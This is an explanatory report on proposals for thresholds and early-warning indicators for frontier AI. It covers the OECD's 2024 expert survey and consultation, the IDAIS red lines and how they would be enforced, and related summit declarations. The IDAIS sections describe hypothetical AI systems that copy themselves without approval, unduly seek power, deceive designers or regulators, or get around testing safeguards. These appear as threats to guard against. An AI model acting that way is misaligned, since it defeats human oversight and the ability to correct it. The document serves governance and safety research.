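# Early-warning indicators and risk thresholds for frontier AI: what the OECD and international dialogues have proposed

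## What thresholds and early-warning indicators are, and who has proposed them

A threshold for frontier AI is a point, fixed in advance, above which someone must test a system more closely, add safeguards, or halt its development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, currently the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people expect to change before a system reaches the threshold. Proposals for both have multiplied since 2023. The people proposing them worry mainly that AI systems will help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out damaging cyberattacks, or escape human control.

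Most of the proposals discussed here come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the international AI summits, and a civil-society campaign for "red lines". These groups use different terms, and some of their apparent disagreement is about wording.

### The gauge, the alert level and the flood

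Suppose a town downstream of a dam has a river gauge on its bridge. The town's flood barriers hold back water up to five metres. Above this flood level, no precaution in the town helps, and the dam's operators must never let the river reach it. Raising the barriers takes six hours, so the council sends out a crew when the river reaches an alert level of three and a half metres.

The gauge reading is an indicator, and on its own it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The alert level is a threshold because reaching it triggers an action. The flood level is what people in AI governance call a red line. The alert level is also an early-warning threshold, because the council set it well below the flood level, leaving hours to respond. That term comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), where it marks the levels of capability at which a model "may cross or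 come close to crossing a red line".

At a November 2024 meeting summarised by the OECD (2025), some members of its Expert Group on AI Futures said that researchers can assess the level of risk from AI empirically, but that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Participants also wanted a reason for any threshold. One good reason would be that risk rises steeply above some value, as it does with the speed of a car.

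Unlike a river gauge and a flood level, which are both in metres, AI measurements and red lines have no common unit. The measurements are test scores, counts of computing operations or records of incidents, while the red lines are sentences, such as the demand that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. Somebody has to argue that a given score means a model is near the line, and the argument can be wrong. Experts at the OECD meeting saw a "significant gap" between what they know how to measure and what they would like to measure.

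"Indicator" also has a looser sense. Participants at the same meeting suggested looking for early indicators of trends in the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that tracks AI publications, incidents, venture capital investment and policies. These data describe the whole field, so a rise in incidents may be a good reason for a government to pay attention, but it is not evidence that a particular model is close to a threshold.

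### Four kinds of threshold

For the OECD's expert survey, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguished four kinds of limit in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. ("Advanced AI" is the OECD's usual name for frontier AI.) They took several of their definitions from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), a paper about how much risk from these systems is acceptable.

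A training compute threshold is a limit on the number of computing operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations. In 2024, the OECD noted in the notice for its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the US executive order then in force had one at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but it is only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do.

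A capability threshold is a level of model ability above which stated safeguards must be in place. Typical safeguards are limits on who gets access, filters against misuse, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published safety frameworks that contain thresholds. Developers often set them for three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and the autonomy of the AI system itself. This account comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post on the OECD's website that shares its main title with the paper by Koessler and colleagues. The post reports on a session that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, held at the Paris summit in February 2025. Developers measure models against thresholds using evaluations, which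 test what a model can do or tends to do.

A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. The blog post gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wants the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. Estimating this kind of risk is much harder for frontier AI. Participants in the Paris session pointed out that the systems are new, keep changing, have little record of past incidents, and serve so many purposes that it is hard to list the ways they might cause harm. Others replied that nuclear power was also a new industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

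A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proponents hold to be unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place.

For example, a model might be able to talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A regulator would learn from a compute threshold only that the model is big enough to warrant scrutiny. A capability threshold would allow the developer to release the model if its filters are good enough, while a red line would prohibit release however good they are. A risk threshold could allow or prohibit release, depending on how many people an attack might kill and how likely an attack remains with the filters on.

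### Where the words slip

Schuett and colleagues defined "red line" but noted that the term has no universally accepted definition. They also warned that "capability threshold", another term they defined, may confuse people. Some practitioners use it to mean a capability paired with the safeguards it calls for, as the survey did, while others mean the capability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing the threshold.

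How companies define a threshold could matter a good deal in practice. Two companies could have identical models that pass the dangerous level on a biology test, and both could have strong filters. If the first company defines the threshold as a capability, it reports that it crossed the threshold and responded properly. If the second defines it as a capability without adequate safeguards, it reports no crossing. A regulator who only counted crossings would conclude that the first company was more dangerous.

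Proposals differ on whether red lines concern only what a model can do or also what it does. The survey's definition covers only capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also covers conduct, stating that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Testers check a capability line by pushing the model as hard as possible, while checking a conduct line requires someone to watch what the model does when nobody is pushing it. A model could easily fail the capability check and pass the conduct check.

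The OECD's own project used "risk threshold" in two senses. In the consultation, which opened in July 2024, the term covered any value that triggers "a response, action, or escalation", wording taken from the US standards agency NIST. That included limits on training compute, so someone who praised risk thresholds in the consultation may have meant a compute limit. In the survey, which went out in mid-September, the term covered only limits on the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues advise reading their results with caution, partly because of differences in how people understood key terms.

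### The bodies and their standing

None of the bodies behind these proposals can bind a developer.

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose 38 member countries use it to compare experience and promote policies. Its Expert Group on AI Futures has three co-chairs: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German government. The group belongs to a network that the OECD describes as advising its working party on AI "in an informal capacity". The group usually meets online for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and it can present evidence and options to governments.

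IDAIS brings together senior scientists, many of them from China and the West. Russell convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, partly to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of the research organisation FAR.AI, now hosts the dialogues. It became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Participants sign consensus statements appealing to states and developers. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, including China's, used the statements as a reference when making policy, but he is a founder describing his own project and names no policy.

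The AI summits are meetings of governments that companies and researchers also attend. At the first, in the United Kingdom in 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration on managing the risks of advanced AI. At the second, in Seoul, 27 countries and 16 companies committed to setting thresholds. These governments and companies have the power to keep their commitments, but the companies' commitments are voluntary and, in the OECD's words, "not enforceable".

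The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal whose signatories include former heads of state and Nobel laureates. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaigners asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. They want the limits to build on companies' voluntary promises and enforce them. The limits would be binding only under an agreement that governments have not yet written.

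Some of the same people are involved in several of these bodies, so when two of the bodies agree, their views are not entirely independent. Russell co-chairs the OECD group and co-founded IDAIS. Bengio, another founder of IDAIS, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the first summit. He presented a draft to the OECD group in November 2024.

Legislation such as the EU's AI Act sets legally binding limits. Elsewhere, companies mostly decide for themselves. They "set, measure, and judge their own limits", according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a civil-society statement on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself.

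### Timeline

The dates of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai come from IDAIS's list of past dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford, the first dialogue | *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing: scientists propose red lines | IDAIS |
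| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: countries and companies promise thresholds | OECD |
| 26 July to 1 October 2024 | OECD public consultation; the expert survey runs from mid-September to mid-October | Schuett and colleagues |
| 6–8 September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice: scientists propose early-warning thresholds | *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris, with a session on thresholds | *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* |
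| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | IDAIS |
| August 2025 | Publication of the OECD survey | Schuett and colleagues |
| 22 September 2025 | Launch of the Global Call at the UN General Assembly | Global Call for AI Red Lines |

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) appeared in February 2026, shortly before India hosted the next summit. Bengio said at its release that the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge". The fifth IDAIS meeting followed in London in April. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

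In July the United Nations held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss the subject, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Six months of consultation had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Campaigners for international thresholds need governments to act, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the submissions, while most groups ranked safety first.

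On 21 September a group of leaders, including heads of government, issued a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. They wanted binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission behind the appeal and described its aims as mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body. Three days later, a year after the Global Call, AI Safety Connect and its partners put the number of leaders at more than 27 and urged all governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now".

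The United States took a different course that month. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and internal controls. The commitment is national and voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a sign that the country would stay with self-regulation. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November, a little over seven weeks before the Global Call's deadline. In it, several governments reaffirmed a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

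## The OECD survey and public consultation of 2024

In June 2024, a month after governments and companies promised at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds for frontier AI, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures met to plan its second year. According to the OECD's summary of the meeting, some members wanted to examine the limitations of such thresholds and how to set them. One member suggested surveying a wider circle of experts, especially in academia and civil society, because the private sector already gets regular requests for advice.

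The OECD and its partners then ran a public consultation and a survey of invited experts. When it announced the consultation, the OECD mentioned the criticism that current thresholds, often just an amount of training compute, are "somewhat arbitrary". It added that some policy documents seem to treat compute as a temporary stand-in until someone works out how to set thresholds for capabilities directly. Schuett and colleagues published the results of both in August 2025, in what they describe as the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI.

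### The consultation

The consultation ran on the OECD.AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, after the OECD extended an original deadline of 10 September. It had six open questions:

- Which publications or other resources on AI risk thresholds are useful?
- How appropriate are thresholds based on compute for reducing the risks of advanced AI?
- What other kinds of threshold would be valuable?
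- How can governments or companies set specific thresholds and measure real systems against them?
- What requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold?
- What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind?

Participants signed in through a service such as Google or Disqus and posted their answers as comments on the page that hosted the questions, *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds*. The OECD also encouraged them to discuss one another's answers there.

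Forty-five people took part in the consultation, one of them anonymously by email. It was open to anyone, but the responses are not a sample of public opinion, because several participants were specialists who had already published on the subject. They included Yoshua Bengio; Francesca Rossi, co-chair of the expert group; Lennart Heim, who had co-written a paper on the uses of compute thresholds; and Sara Hooker, who had written one on their limitations.

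The first question produced 79 recommendations. The paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues received the most mentions, with 11, followed by Heim's paper with eight and Hooker's with seven.

Two policy analysts read the comments and drew up a list of topics, such as the benefits of compute thresholds and ways to set thresholds of any kind. Each analyst then labelled the comments independently. They grouped similar labels, compared their results and resolved the differences. Schuett and colleagues' figures for the consultation are therefore counts of participants who made a given point. For example, ten people suggested scenario planning as a way to set thresholds, and eight suggested adopting established standards, including rules from fields such as data privacy and healthcare. Nobody asked the other 35 about scenario planning, so the counts show which ideas came to mind but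 are a poor guide to how much support each idea had.

In response to the survey's open questions, five participants asked for thresholds based on economic impact, such as the value that AI adds by automating research and development. None of the survey's statements covers this kind of threshold.

### The survey and its respondents

Schuett and colleagues emailed the survey to 379 people in mid-September 2024 and closed it in mid-October, after three extensions. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, academia and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, at universities such as Stanford and MIT, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and research institutes. Most were well established, with a median of 2,250 citations. In all, 166 people (43.8%) took part.

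Respondents first read background information and definitions. They then rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know". They could skip any question and explain their answers in writing. Before the survey launched, the authors had asked researchers at outside institutions in several parts of the world to check the statements for bias and clarity.

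Most results are mean agreement (M), the average answer on that scale. An M of 1 could mean that everyone somewhat agreed with a statement, or that half the respondents strongly agreed and the other half had no view either way.

Of the respondents, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society. The United States accounted for 31.0%, the United Kingdom for 16.4%, France for 13.8%, Canada for 5.2% and the rest of the world for the remaining third. Men made up 64.7% and women 26.7%, and the remaining 8.6% preferred not to give their gender.

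These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 116, the number who completed the survey. The demographic questions came at the end, so the table probably leaves out the 50 or so people who stopped earlier. It includes about 36 people from the United States and about 25 from companies.

The research team pooled the survey's written comments with the consultation's answers. Three analysts reviewed them separately and kept a comment for a given theme only if at least two considered it relevant. Each analyst then devised categories for the comments, and the team agreed on a common set and chose quotations to illustrate it. The M values come from the survey alone, and the consultation adds reasons, objections and examples.

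### What respondents wanted from a threshold

Across the whole survey, respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (M = 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), enforceable by government authorities (1.46) and justified by explicit arguments (1.42). They agreed that thresholds should allow for uncertainty, for instance by including a safety margin (1.38), and be similar across countries (1.14).

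Two of these words, "future-proof" and "enforceable", are ambiguous. A "future-proof" threshold could be one that stays valid as the technology changes or one that is periodically updated to match it. The survey statement used the second meaning, but Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the term may have confused people. Some respondents may have read "enforceable" as a property of the threshold itself, and others as a call for new legal powers.

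Respondents were much less interested in whether thresholds are quantitative (0.62). Nearly a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that a threshold should be a number or a range of numbers, the largest neutral share for any statement. This is somewhat at odds with the demand for outside verification, because numerical limits are easier to verify. An auditor with the records can check whether the number of operations used in training exceeds a limit. If the limit is that a model must not "substantially" help someone build a weapon, the auditor first has to decide what counts as substantial, and the developer may well disagree.

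Respondents also did not have to choose between the qualities they rated, even though some of them can conflict. A threshold harmonised across a dozen governments may be slow to update, because all of them would have to agree to the change. A wide safety margin could make a threshold harder to justify, because some of the systems above it will be harmless. The scores show that hardly anyone objects to these qualities in principle, but a regulator can't use the scores to decide which quality to give up first.

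Respondents agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what that justification should be. The survey offered four possible foundations for a risk threshold, and the most popular, expert opinion, scored only 0.63. The paper adds that clear reasons why a system above a given capability threshold would be dangerous are often missing, and that much of the work on how AI might lead to harm is not public.

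### How many thresholds, and when to check them

Respondents agreed that there should be different thresholds, based on different metrics and serving different roles (1.13). For example, one type might be used to identify systems that need closer testing, and another to determine whether a developer may release them. Respondents supported capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines, and were close to neutral on compute thresholds.

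They were much less sure about the number of levels. The statements about risk thresholds show the difficulty:

| Statement | M |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, need different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
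| There should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks | 0.02 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | -0.67 |

Respondents wanted an upper threshold (1.25) and, a little less strongly, a lower one (0.91), but they were neutral on a scheme with exactly those two thresholds (0.02). Perhaps they took "two tiers" to mean only two, or thought that the right number would vary with the type of harm. Several commented that it depends on context. A policymaker could conclude that experts favour a two-level scheme or that they have no view on it, depending on which scores they read.

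The five statements with the most "I don't know" answers were all about the number of compute or risk thresholds. For example, 13.7% of respondents didn't know whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold. This uncertainty seems reasonable, because the number of tiers a scheme needs depends on what happens at each tier, which the survey didn't specify.

Respondents wanted developers to check systems against thresholds repeatedly. They most favoured checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30), and also supported checks after deployment (1.04). Support was weaker for checks during training (0.83) and weakest for checks before training starts (0.46). Checks before training would give the longest warning, but there is no model to test at that stage, so a developer would have to rely on a forecast or on the amount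 of compute it plans to use.

### Expected problems and disagreements

Respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), almost as strongly as they supported external verification. They also expected companies to downplay risks, deliberately or not, to stay below thresholds (1.44). Consistent with these concerns, the least popular statement in the survey was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (-1.43).

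Another concern was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target (1.20). For example, a developer that wanted to avoid extra scrutiny could stop training just short of a compute limit and improve the model by other means. Respondents also agreed that methods for estimating risk are unreliable (1.23) and that the limitations of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). Since they also scored verifiability highly, they wanted outsiders to verify risks and capabilities that they thought nobody could yet measure well.

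Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have produced a standard deviation of 2, and answers spread evenly over the five options would have produced about 1.4. The highest value in the survey was 0.97, for the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. Next came the statements that development should pause when a system exceeds a capability threshold (0.958) and that open models, whose weights are broadly available, should have separate thresholds (0.945). They describe respondents as "divided" on the role of compute, but a standard deviation of 0.97 suggests a spread of mild opinions rather than two opposing camps.

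The split between the private sector and everyone else was clearer. Private-sector respondents were less enthusiastic about all five statements with the largest gaps. They tended to disagree that compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny (-0.167), while other respondents tended to agree (0.788). They also disagreed with having separate thresholds for open models. They agreed with telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but less strongly than others did (0.5 against 1.333).

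The split between private-sector and other respondents may rest on very few people. All five private-sector averages are exact multiples of 1/12, and all five averages for the other respondents are exact multiples of 1/33. These averages fit a comparison of 12 people from companies and 33 from elsewhere, although 24 and 66 would also fit. The margin of error is wide in any case. On the statement about compute and further scrutiny, for example, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5 points on the five-point scale. The direction of the gap seems fairly reliable and is unsurprising, since companies would bear the cost of most of these measures.

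### What the design can show

The biggest gap in the survey is that it never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. The survey report acknowledges this, and accepts that 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The questions about compute and capabilities may also have steered respondents towards thresholds based on properties of the model. Some respondents objected to this, and four thought the format too restrictive for anyone who disagreed with its underlying assumptions. A few used the comments to question whether thresholds should be used at all.

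Another survey from the same year did ask about effectiveness. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures for reducing risk. One measure was a set of red lines for risk or capabilities, drawn by a third party, that would immediately halt development or deployment if crossed. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 97% considered it technically feasible. These ratings put it among the eight measures the paper recommends as priorities, but more experts (70–91%) agreed that reporting safety incidents and security threats would be effective.

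This is better evidence for thresholds than anything in the OECD survey, though it has weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues had their experts assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it. The OECD's respondents were worried about these same things. Only about six of the 76 experts (7.9%) worked in industry.

The OECD survey had a respectable participation rate, with 116 of 379 people, or 31%, answering to the end. In the survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 163 of 826 experts with trackable invitations, or 20%, did so. Still, people who care about thresholds were probably more likely to reply to the OECD. The number of answers also fell steadily, from about 160 per statement in the first question to about 113 in the last. A smaller and more patient group therefore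 scored the later statements, so small differences in score between early and late statements mean little.

The respondents' geography is a more serious limitation for an international proposal. Respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom and France made up 61% of those who completed the survey. The published breakdown includes any respondents from China, one of the two countries most important to frontier AI, under "Others". The support for international harmonisation therefore comes mainly from experts in a few Western countries, and the survey provides little evidence about whether experts elsewhere would accept the same thresholds.

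The survey's lead author, Jonas Schuett, was also not neutral about its subject. He had co-written the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Several survey statements covered parts of this scheme. If the survey had simply led respondents towards Schuett's views, these statements should have scored very well, but some did not. The statement on using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds got lukewarm support, with an average of 0.56. The paper had also advised against making risk thresholds the sole basis of a strict decision rule, and a similar statement averaged 0.00.

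The answers date from the autumn of 2024. The US executive order with its compute threshold is no longer in force, and AI systems have since become far more capable. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they went from solving 2% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Views on what evaluations can measure, or on how much compute a dangerous model needs, could be out of date within a year, though views on principles, such as the need for outside verification, probably age slowly.

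The paper contains some errors, though none changes the M values. The diagram of the sample shows 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171, not 166. In the large chart of all the results, the captions of questions 10 to 12 are in the wrong places. The bars under "Who should verify whether AI systems exceed any thresholds?" show answers about what companies should do when a threshold is exceeded, so the text is a safer source for figures. The appendix lists 47 consultation participants where the text has 45, and four names, not three, appear in the lists for both exercises.

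### What the OECD did with the results

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the survey as a white paper on 29 August 2025. Three of its six authors work at the OECD, and the others at the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper is not an OECD recommendation, which member governments adopt together, as they did with the OECD AI Principles. Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

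The expert group had seen preliminary results in November 2024, long before publication. Members asked when thresholds are appropriate and said that thresholds would have to account for specific uses in specific sectors, according to the OECD's summary. At the same meeting, Yuko Harayama, who heads a support centre in Tokyo for the OECD's partnership on AI, presented possible projects for 2025. One was to take stock of red lines in high-risk industries and identify those that are technically achievable and politically feasible. An expert called this timely because the first provisions of the EU's AI Act would take effect in February 2025, but warned that bans can restrict useful applications.

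Members preferred to work on scenarios, meaning structured descriptions of how AI might develop. They felt that the group should concentrate on foresight, which they thought it did better than others. They had made a similar point in June, when several also warned against duplicating the work of the new government AI safety institutes. The discussion settled on scenarios, but the summary records no decision to drop thresholds.

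OECD staff continued working on thresholds for a few more months. On 7 February 2025 Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division and a co-author of the survey, presented the findings in Paris at a session the OECD organised with the UK's AI institute. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office, along with a nuclear regulation specialist from the OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency. Afterwards the organisers asked for collaborators and published a list of open questions about how to measure each type of threshold, how to make thresholds harder to game, and what should happen when a system crosses one. The survey had already raised all of these questions, and the session did not settle them.

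Thresholds were no longer on the agenda when the expert group next met, on 17 March 2025. The OECD (2025) summary describes two new projects, one on agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) and one on how capable AI may become. For the second project, the co-chairs proposed four scenarios for 2035, ranging from a plateau to a transformative advance. Experts replied that AI could advance extremely fast and that policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030, or even 2027.

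The result was the working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, which the expert group reviewed before publication in February 2026. It sets out four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible and decline to assign probabilities to them. Like the survey, the paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

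The scenario paper describes each future using the OECD's AI capability indicators, which rate nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on scales from 1 to 5. These indicators could be useful for early warning, because a government could follow the scores over time to see which scenario is coming true. To turn a score into a threshold, though, someone would have to decide which level calls for action and what the action is. The scales are also very broad. A regulator who saw "problem solving" rise from 3 to 4 would learn little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

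The OECD's other work in this area has moved towards disclosure. Eunseo Choi, who also co-wrote the survey, lists the consultation and the Paris panel on a personal web page, *Projects*, along with version 2.0 of the HAIP Reporting Framework. The framework is a voluntary scheme in which organisations report how they govern AI and manage its risks. Developers that take part do not have to accept anyone else's threshold.

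The survey left open how to justify and harmonise specific thresholds, a question researchers elsewhere have taken up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for deriving common thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For misuse, the method starts from expected harm and models the routes by which a system could cause that harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. The paper uses this method to propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though the numbers are very uncertain. There was less data on biological weapons, and expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage are still missing.

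## The scientists' dialogues: red lines with early-warning thresholds below them

The scientists of IDAIS named five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. They met in Venice about a week before the OECD emailed its survey in mid-September, and proposed early-warning thresholds below those lines. While the OECD asked experts to rate the qualities of a good threshold, IDAIS started with the outcomes its members most feared and worked back to what a developer should have to prove.

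### Five red lines

Red lines were on the agenda from the first meeting, in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The 19 signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they also asked for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy of it. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.) Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said that developers who can't do that "cannot build or deploy their systems."

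The Oxford signatories did not say what the red lines were. They wanted governments to register all models above a "certain capability threshold", including open-source copies, but did not say where the threshold should be. The group specified the red lines five months later in Beijing. The table paraphrases the red lines from the IDAIS statement and identifies the words a regulator would have to define or measure.

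| Red line | What no AI system should do | What it limits | Words that need a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | An ability | "improve", "assistance" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Actions | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | An effect on other people | "substantially" |
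| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | An ability | "serious", "equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | An ability | "consistently" |

### Abilities, actions and undefined words

Three of the lines prohibit an ability, so a model that could copy itself without approval would cross the line even if it had never done so. But a model's abilities depend on where it runs. A model that can't copy itself out of a sealed network might be able to copy itself from a server with an internet connection and the right passwords.

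The Beijing signatories wrote about an "AI system", which might mean the model together with the controls around it. On that reading, a developer could avoid crossing the red line by securing the model, but might cross it if someone stole the weights. If "AI system" means the model alone, securing it makes no difference to whether the line is crossed.

"Improve itself" is harder to define. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the AI researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for autonomous research. Even supporters expected the lines to be hard to apply. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better ones. For instance, a limit on the share of a company's code that AI writes would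 be fairly easy to check, but a company could exceed it without any runaway improvement.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead bases its threshold for automated AI research on increases in the rate of AI progress. This is closer to what people fear, but the warning may come late because the acceleration has to begin before anyone can measure it.

The power-seeking red line covers only actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. An AI agent that earns money for its owner or wins followers online gains some influence through its assigned work, so a regulator would have to decide how much influence is undue. One workable measure might be whether the system exceeds the access its operators granted. An agent that gave itself administrator rights would then have crossed the line. This measure would miss a system whose users kept giving it more control because it was useful.

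The word "substantially" makes the weapons red line hard to define. Testers can compare the success rates of people who have a model's help and people who have only the internet. But a doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and a regulator might well treat the two differently. The result also depends on who takes part in the test. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight co-authors write that what counts as effective advice on weapons varies with the user's intent and background knowledge. They argue that a good red line should be clear and measurable, obviously justified, and the same everywhere. A ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction is obviously justified but, by their own account, difficult to define clearly.

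The other four red lines depend on the one for deception, because testers can put very little trust in a good result on any other test if the system can consistently fool them. Deception is also hard to test for. An honest system and a very deceptive one would both pass, so a failure is much more informative than a pass.

The signatories seem to have known that their lines were unfinished. They called the list "non-exhaustive" and asked for ways to test the lines before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also put the onus on developers to show that their systems would stay behind the lines, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A proof would be much stronger than an evaluation, because it would show that a system cannot cross the line, as long as certain assumptions hold, whereas an evaluation shows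 only that the system did not cross it in the tests it was given.

### The level below the line

The Venice meeting concentrated on how to enforce the Beijing lines. Under the scheme that IDAIS published afterwards:

1. Scientists build agreement on the red lines, starting from the Beijing list.
2. They set early-warning thresholds, in the form of capability levels, below those lines.
3. Governments require developers to test their models regularly for worrying capabilities. Before deployment, independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
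4. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
5. For a model above a threshold, the developer must submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Governments could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approve it.
6. After release, monitoring continues. Automatic checks could confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone runs it in a setting for which it was not designed.

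Crossing an early-warning threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A model below the threshold can go ahead unless a test finds something dangerous, but once it crosses the threshold, it can't go ahead until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. The signatories reasoned that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". A test can therefore detect signs of danger without being thorough enough to rule danger out.

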